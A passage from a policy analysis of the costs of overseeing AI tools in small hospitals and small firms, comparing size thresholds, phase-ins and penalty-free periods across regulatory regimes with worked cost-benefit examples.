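Lu and colleagues at Stanford recorded their staff time, which few hospitals have published. Testing took an average of 115 hours in each of three departments, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours. Clinicians needed about seven hours to answer the questions, but the team spent 24 hours requesting their answers and another 24 organising chocolates as a reward. The team estimates that a repeat would take 75 hours because they could reuse their code.

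The table extends this to a year of overseeing one tool at a hospital where 30 staff use it. The 115 hours come from Stanford, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions. The last column covers the case where a shared service does the statistical work, which took 63 of the 115 hours.

| Task | What others could do once for many hospitals | Hours if the hospital works alone | Hours with shared help |
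|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | A shared service compares products | 40 | 10 |
| Local testing | A shared service writes the code and analyses the results | 115 | 52 |
| Training reviewers | The provider writes the course, but staff still have to take it | 40 | 30 |
| Watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy | A shared service tracks the figures and the hospital investigates changes | 48 | 12 |
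| Handling errors | The provider repairs the product, but the hospital has to protect its patients | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | | **267** | **128** |

Working alone, the hospital spends nearly seven weeks of one person's time on the tool. Nine such tools would take about 2,400 hours, more than a full-time job. Hospitals in a group can share comparisons, code and courses, which probably explains much of the gap between them and independent hospitals.

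Published accounts of larger programmes suggest that the figures in the table may be too low. *Paying for clinical AI* describes a health system where a team of ten supported a single note-writing tool for more than 2,400 clinicians. At the same ratio, a hospital with 24 clinicians would need a tenth of a full-time employee, which is hard to hire. The Digital Medicine Society's hypothetical first-year budget for a sepsis tool is more than $800,000, of which the licence is $150,000.

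Hospitals can save time by checking a sample of cases. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* calls it unrealistic to review every case after installation, and suggests looking at those where the radiologist overruled the software, among others. A small hospital could review a few of these a week. But a sample of only these cases would miss any where the radiologist accepted a wrong answer, so it also needs some where the radiologist and the software agreed.

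### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Staff also need time to review the tool's output, and this time grows with the number of alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that staff would have to review 21 to 35 sepsis alerts to catch one case that developed within the next twelve hours. If each alert takes a nurse two minutes, that is 42 to 70 minutes per case. The nurse also dismisses at least 20 false alarms for every real one, which makes it easy to dismiss the real one too. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

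Reviewers can also trust a tool too much. In a randomised experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without help and 76% with a good model's predictions. Their accuracy fell to 62% when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Showing them the reasons for the biased predictions helped little.

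Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded about 20% of the images correctly, and the most experienced about 46%. When the suggestion was correct, both groups got about 80% right.

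A small hospital is less likely to have an experienced specialist on duty, so its reviewers may be the most likely to accept a wrong answer. Neither experiment reproduced the pressure of a busy ward, which could make reviewers worse at catching errors, but clinicians on a ward can also examine the patient and ask questions. Either way, a hospital that names a trained overseer, as the EU will require for high-risk systems, can't assume that person will catch most errors.

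### What US rules ask of hospitals

A 2024 federal rule against discrimination in healthcare gave hospitals that take federal money until May 2025 to start looking for decision tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability. They had to make reasonable efforts to find these tools and reduce the risk of discrimination. The health department said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, and would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small one without one.

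The rule scales obligations to a hospital's size without setting a threshold, and has the same advantages and drawbacks as Colorado's "commercially reasonable" reviews. It covers discrimination, not accuracy, so it doesn't require a hospital to find out whether a sepsis model misses half of all cases.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, addressed accuracy more directly in guidance it published with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals test tools locally and keep monitoring them, but it is voluntary, and many small rural hospitals rely on state inspections instead of Joint Commission accreditation.

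Another 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health record software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. A developer can do this once for all its customers, which takes far less work than having each hospital investigate. This information can't replace a local test, because the same sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to the next.

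### Money for tools and money for testing

The federal government's $50 billion Rural Health Transformation Program gives states money for rural healthcare, and many plan to spend some of it on AI. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, report little evidence that AI improves patients' health or access to care in rural areas. It is also unclear how well the states will track the results. The head of technology at a rural hospital in Nebraska told Zionts and Tahir that AI already saves clinicians time and reduces burnout, which matters where staff are scarce.

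A grant that covers only the software would leave a hospital with most of the cost. In the Digital Medicine Society's example, the licence is less than a fifth of the first-year budget. A state could instead pay one team to test the same products for all its rural hospitals. If twenty hospitals each saved the 139 hours in the table, that would free about 2,800 hours a year per tool, minus the team's own time.

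Richwine and colleagues also suggest that the rural programme could help hospitals build their capacity for AI. They cite the Health AI Partnership, which works with individual hospitals and clinics, as one existing effort to help, but give no results for it. The savings in the table are a guess until such a service publishes its costs and the errors it finds.

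## Setting a threshold and a timetable: the cases compared

US law does not exempt small hospitals from checking their AI tools, but lawmakers have tried many kinds of relief in finance, pollution and AI regulation. The table compares them.

| Case | What decided the relief | Form of relief | Who bore its cost | Where the risk went | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control audits of US listed companies | Value of outsiders' shares | Delays, then exemption | Investors | Stayed in exempt companies | No, it grew |
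| US banks | Assets and some measures of risk | Lighter tiers | Perhaps the deposit insurance fund, when SVB failed | Grew inside a lighter tier | No |
| US lending | Whether the lender is a bank | Nonbanks not covered | Partly taxpayers, through loan guarantees | To nonbanks, and partly back to banks | No |
| Iowa pig farms | Number of pigs | Lighter duties | People downstream | To mid-sized farms | No |
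| Old US factories | Age of the plant | Grandfathering | People breathing the air | Stayed in old plants | Only for plants that changed |
| EU chemicals | Hazard and tonnage | Three deadlines | Users of little-studied chemicals | Stayed in low-volume chemicals | Yes, on time |
| Lead in US gasoline | Refinery capacity | Looser limits | People exposed to lead | The EPA forecast a move to small refineries | Yes, nine months late |
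| US biofuel | Refinery capacity | Renewable exemption | Ethanol producers, later larger refiners | The duty moved, not a risk | No |
| US fuel tanks | Number of tanks and owner's wealth | Later deadlines for insurance | Drivers, through a fuel tax | Stayed in old tanks | Yes, about three years late |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Type of system | Later start for everyone | People the systems assess | Unknown | Due to end in 2027 and 2028 |
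| Colorado AI law | No size test | Flexible wording and a cure period | Rejected applicants | Unknown | Cure period ends in 2030 |
| California decision rules | Revenue and trade in data | Exemption | Applicants to exempt firms | Unknown | No |

Relief has ended completely in only three cases. Two of them, chemicals and lead, involved mostly one-off work. In the third, public funds in most states spared tank owners much of the cost of insurance.

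### One threshold, with numbers

Bradford says a rule should cover a firm only if the harm it prevents there exceeds the fixed and variable costs of complying. Let *n* now be the number of people a firm's software assesses each year, and let *b* be the harm that the duty prevents per person. The rule should cover the firm if

*b* × *n* > *F* + *v* × *n*

which gives

threshold = *F* / (*b* − *v*)

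Take the €10,000 fixed cost from the letting agency example. Reviewing one score takes the overseer 90 seconds, which costs €1 at €40 an hour. Suppose the overseer catches one wrongful rejection for every thousand applicants, and each would have cost the applicant €5,000. The harm prevented is then €5 per applicant, and the threshold is

€10,000 / (€5 − €1) = 2,500 applicants a year

The agency with twelve staff and 8,000 applicants should have the duty, because complying would cost €18,000 and prevent €40,000 of harm. The manufacturer with a thousand staff and a thousand applicants should not, because complying would cost €11,000 and prevent €5,000 of harm.

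The threshold depends heavily on *b*, the harm prevented per applicant, which nobody has measured for AI oversight. If *b* is €2, the threshold rises to 10,000, and at €1 or less the duty isn't worth imposing on anyone. If templates and free training halve the fixed cost, the threshold falls to 1,250, so public support can extend protection to applicants at smaller firms.

Some of the uncertainty is about values. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, studied the value above which New Zealand should tax parcels from abroad. If the government only wants to maximise revenue after its own costs, that threshold is the cost of processing a parcel divided by the tax rate, or $200 if processing costs $30 and the tax is 15%. But Creedy stresses that no optimal threshold is free of value judgements. To set one for tenant screening, someone has to decide how much a wrongful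 rejection matters compared with a landlord's costs.

### Pierce's case against exempting small firms

The law professor Richard Pierce argues that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation tries to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. If he is right, regulation prevents more harm per applicant at small firms than at large ones.

Bradford replies that some exemption is still worthwhile, because a firm with almost no applicants can cause almost no harm but would pay the whole fixed cost. He adds that Pierce compares a rule for everyone with no rule, when a rule that exempts the smallest firms might do better than either.

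Pierce's argument still lowers the threshold a great deal. Suppose the harm prevented at a firm with *n* applicants is 500 × √*n* euros. This is €50,000 for a firm with 10,000 applicants, or €5 each, as before, and €5,000 for a firm with 100 applicants, or €50 each. With the same compliance costs, the threshold falls from 2,500 applicants to about 440.

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) gives one reason to take Pierce seriously. A standard argument for regulating in advance is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they cause, yet these firms are often exempt. Texas avoided this problem by requiring bonds from even its smallest oil producers.

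### When firms shrink to escape

The formula assumes that firms stay the same size whatever the rule. Suppose instead that an agency can turn applicants away, and that it earns €10 of profit on each one. An agency above the threshold then compares two losses:

loss from complying = €10,000 + €1 × *n*

loss from cutting back = €10 × (*n* − threshold)

The table shows what four agencies do under two thresholds.

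| Applicants a year | Threshold of 2,500 | Threshold of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 2,000 | Exempt | Cuts back to 1,250 |
| 3,000 | Cuts back to 2,500 | Complies |
| 4,000 | Complies | Complies |

With the threshold at 2,500, every agency with up to about 3,900 applicants cuts back, including many that the formula was meant to cover. With the threshold at 1,250, exactly the agencies with more than 2,500 applicants comply. If other exempt agencies take the applicants turned away and earn the same profit on them, 1,250 is the better threshold.

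The lower threshold makes agencies with between 1,250 and 2,500 applicants cut back for no benefit. This matters little if their business moves to a competitor, but more if landlords can't find anyone else to let their flats. If an agency can get under a threshold by splitting its paperwork between two companies, it can do so at almost no expense, and neither threshold works.

### What the theory adds

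Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance is cheaper per unit for large firms, lighter rules for small ones can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Kaplow points out that their "regulations" are taxes on output, and that their regulator can see how efficient each firm is, which real regulators usually can't. Douglas and Land Pejoska's *Regulation and small business*, a survey for the Australian Treasury, also finds that tiers can raise a rule's net benefit, but that they discourage small firms from growing.

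*The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) studies a tax that firms must collect if their sales are above a certain level. If firm sizes are fixed, the best threshold balances the revenue from one more firm against the cost of collecting it. If firms can adjust their size, some cluster just below the threshold, leaving a gap just above it.

Using Canadian data and a 15% tax, Keen and Mintz found a best threshold of about $101,500 in sales. At the time, Canadian firms had to register at $30,000. More than half of firms would be exempt, but the firms still covered produced over 90% of output in all except one simulation.

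They also found that there may be two good thresholds, one very low and one very high. Few firms are near enough to either one to change their behaviour. The case for a very high threshold may not carry over to AI, because it depends on large firms doing most of the activity, and nobody has measured what share of tenant or job screening small firms do.

Under Kaplow's model, in the example with a threshold of 2,500, an agency with about 3,890 applicants loses about €13,900 whether it complies or cuts back. If it cuts back, it saves as much in compliance costs as it gives up in profit, so the only net effect on society is the change in harm.

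Suppose each applicant suffers an average of €8 of harm without oversight and €3 with it. The agency causes about €11,700 of harm if it complies and €20,000 if it cuts back, so society is worse off if it cuts back. But if oversight reduces the average harm only to €7, the agency causes about €27,200 of harm by complying, and society is better off if it cuts back.

This leads Kaplow to three conclusions that contradict common assumptions:

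- firms that shrink to escape a rule can be a benefit of the rule, not a side effect
- higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a larger exemption
- the best exemption can be none at all, because an exemption also keeps firms in business whose profits are smaller than the harm they cause

Kaplow's model assumes that when a firm produces less, other firms don't make up the difference. That assumption fits some kinds of pollution better than tenant screening, where an applicant turned away by one agency still needs a home and will probably apply to another agency. The third conclusion should worry lawmakers most, because it contradicts Bradford's simpler model, in which firms don't change size.

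### How far a threshold's effects reach

Bunching studies look only at firms near a threshold, but the threshold may also affect firms much further away. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish rule in force from 1973 to 2009. Firms with more than €50,500 of yearly depreciation, a measure of how much equipment they own, paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher.

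A firm that limits its growth this year starts next year from a smaller base, so the shortfall accumulates. If 2% of small firms become large each year and 8% of large firms become small, 20% of firms are large in the long run. If a threshold deters a quarter of the small firms that would have become large, that share falls to about 16%.

The Finnish rule reduced the number of firms above the threshold by about 18%. The reduction extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold. The researchers estimate that the rule reduced employment, equipment and value added at the affected firms by about 10%. A standard comparison of firms above and below the threshold finds almost no effect, because firms that limited their growth to stay below it look like ordinary small firms.

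Similarly, after Pakistan doubled the sales threshold for value-added tax, revenue at firms that the old threshold had held back rose by about 38%, according to *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2024).

French labour rules that begin at 50 employees seem to have done less damage. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) finds that the rules act like a one-off cost of about a year's average salary plus a tiny payroll tax. Removing them would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%, and by much less if new firms can enter easily. A cost due every year, such as a payroll tax or AI oversight, may deter growth more than a one-off cost.

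Some small firms accept duties they could avoid. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019) found that UK firms bunch below the threshold for value-added tax, but that almost half of the firms below it register voluntarily. Firms that sell mostly to other businesses are more likely to register. A recruiter might likewise volunteer for AI oversight if its corporate clients asked for it, but a landlord's applicants don't have that influence.

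### Staff, revenue, people or severity

Bradford argues that the right measure of size depends on what a rule protects. For a minimum wage, it might be the number of employees; for rules on selling shares, it might be the amount raised. For AI that assesses people, this suggests counting the people assessed and considering what is at stake for each of them.

A firm with ten staff and €2 million in revenue could screen job applicants for employers, using software that makes recommendations about a million different people a year. Small firms could reach that many people long before AI could do much of their work. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012.

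The table shows which firms each of four possible thresholds would cover. The online shop also has ten staff, and its software suggests products to a million customers.

| Duty begins at | Screening firm | Online shop | Letting agency, 12 staff | Manufacturer, 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 staff | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| €50 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
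| 2,500 people a year | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| 2,500 people a year, in serious decisions only | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

Thresholds based on staff or revenue misclassify every firm except the shop. A threshold based on the number of people affected classifies the other three correctly but also covers the shop, where a bad suggestion does almost no harm. Only a threshold that combines the number of people affected with the severity of the harm sorts all four firms sensibly.

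Severity can also change the threshold. If oversight prevents €50 of harm per person instead of €5, perhaps because the software affects medical care, the threshold falls from 2,500 people to about 200. Estimating harm in euros for every use would be impractical, so a list of serious uses like the EU's is probably the best substitute.

Covering the screening firm doesn't settle what it should have to do. Reviewing a million recommendations at 90 seconds each would take 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 15 full-time employees, and would cost half the firm's revenue. The duty is still justified under the formula, because it would prevent €5 million of harm for about €1 million, but the firm would have to raise its prices sharply or close.

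A duty with a mostly fixed cost would suit this firm better. A yearly test for errors and bias that cost €100,000 would add only ten cents to each recommendation. The usual argument for lighter duties on small firms is that they can't spread a fixed cost, but this firm can spread it over a million people. A landlord with 180 applicants can review every score more easily than it can pay for a test.

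The main weakness of counting people is that regulators find the count hard to check. Payroll and tax records show a firm's staff and revenue, but the number of scores may appear only in the firm's own logs. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the regulator could ask the provider for the number instead.

Firms will also try to stay under a threshold based on harm. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* finds firms clustering just below the emissions threshold in California's carbon market. If they do this by emitting less, the public benefits. An agency trying to stay under a threshold on the number of people it scores might have staff read more applications properly, but it might also discard applicants by postcode before scoring the rest.

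California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, impose their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold works fairly well because training such a model is so expensive that most companies able to do it have large revenues, though a well-funded start-up could have a powerful model and almost no sales. Buying access to a model costs far less, so a deployer's revenue is a poor indicator of how many people it affects. The screening firm would need hundreds of times its current revenue to reach the threshold.

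### A jump or a gradual rise

A sudden jump in obligations at a size threshold, like the Finnish one, gives firms a reason to stop growing. A gradual increase with size, like the stepped lead limits for small US refineries, removes much of that incentive.

Part of an oversight duty could increase gradually. If an agency had to review only the scores after its 2,500th, passing the threshold would cost it about €10,000, the fixed cost, instead of about €12,500. A scale with many steps also takes time to understand, which partly defeats its purpose for a small firm.

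Relief can also depend on a firm's age. ITIF's *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018) proposes that Congress focus its help on businesses less than two years old, on the grounds that small firms are usually less productive and pay lower wages. Such relief ends automatically, as does the 2012 JOBS Act's relief for newly listed companies, which has a five-year limit. But a new AI firm can affect many people in its first two years, when it has the least experience of what goes wrong.

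### Firms that split and firms that race ahead

A firm can stay below a threshold by splitting up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion* describes American scrap dealers that split into two businesses as they approached a sales limit, sometimes with one brother running each. The institute campaigns against regulation, but its example is plausible, and the federal pig farm rules already count adjoining farms with the same owner as one.

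Counting affiliates together works less well for AI, because harm can spread through shared software as well as shared ownership. A thousand independent letting agencies that use one scoring product have no common owner, so the rule would treat each as a separate small risk.

SVB's failure supports thresholds that respond to growth, such as a transition period that ends early if a bank keeps expanding. The need is more urgent for AI because software use can grow much faster. SVB took two years to triple in size, while a software firm whose volume grew by half each month would reach about 130 times its starting volume in a year. A one-year transition, or a threshold based on last year's total, would be almost useless for such a firm. Monthly counts would help, though small firms would need some protection from sudden duties after a single busy month.

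### Dates that follow the danger

The EU's chemical registration supports putting the most dangerous uses first, and the US fuel tank deadlines show the cost of doing the opposite.

The EU AI Act sets its compliance dates by type of system, but more dangerous systems don't always come first. AI in medical devices has a later date than tenant scoring because separate product safety laws cover medical devices.

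A phase-in order based on danger is also harder to fix in advance for AI than for chemicals. A carcinogen registered in 2010 was the same substance in 2018, but a provider may update a scoring product many times during a phase-in, and a deployer may start using a general chatbot for something new. Dates based on how a deployer uses a system would stay accurate longer than dates based on the product, because refusing someone a home is equally serious whatever software is involved.

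Fixed end dates held for chemicals, where exceptions were narrow, but not for small US listed companies. The EU has already moved its AI dates once. A narrow exception would suit a deployer waiting for a late document from its provider, because the regulator can check that the document is missing. The regulator would find it much harder to check whether an overseer is ready, so exceptions for that reason could easily become routine.

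### South Korea's year without fines

A government can also start a duty on time but delay the penalties. South Korea did this with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 with a penalty-free period due to end a year later.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, thinks South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment in the first year could be a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has a commercial interest in such laws because it sells services to companies they cover.

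The guidance seems to have lagged behind. Six months after the law took effect, companies were still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as "high-impact", the law's category for sensitive uses, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In December, a month before the grace period on fines was due to end, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, arguing that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria were unsettled, according to 김's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (2026). Small firms and start-ups also said they weren't ready.

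The request closely resembles the SEC's experience, but the employers have a reasonable point. A year without fines helps a firm prepare only if it knows what to prepare for. If the government finishes the criteria during that year, firms have less than a year to prepare, and small firms without a lawyer probably lose the most.

A penalty-free period still has an advantage over a later start date because the duty is already in force, so officials can find out which parts firms struggle with before anyone pays a fine. Colorado's cure period puts more pressure on firms because the attorney general can refuse to grant it.

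### Moving the duty to the provider

Suppose a thousand agencies each score 2,000 applicants a year with the same product. Each is below the threshold of 2,500, so the formula exempts them all, and 2 million applicants a year are scored without an overseer. If the law covered every agency, together they would spend €12 million to prevent €10 million of harm.

Suppose the provider could prevent €3 of the €5 of harm per applicant by testing and correcting its product. This would cost €1 million and prevent €6 million of harm. Oversight by the agencies could then prevent only the remaining €2 per applicant, so their threshold would rise from 2,500 to 10,000 applicants. Stronger duties on providers therefore justify lighter duties on small deployers.

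Chemical companies in the EU shared safety data in a similar way. But a chemical has the same properties whoever sells it, while the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals. A provider also can't make a lettings manager think before accepting a red score. Some of the harm can be prevented only where the decision is made, and that share probably varies a great deal between uses.

Providers can be small too. If a two-person start-up makes the product that the thousand agencies use, relief based on its headcount would weaken protection for all 2 million applicants. The EU's relief for small providers has this weakness because it depends on a provider's staff and turnover, not on how many people its customers assess.
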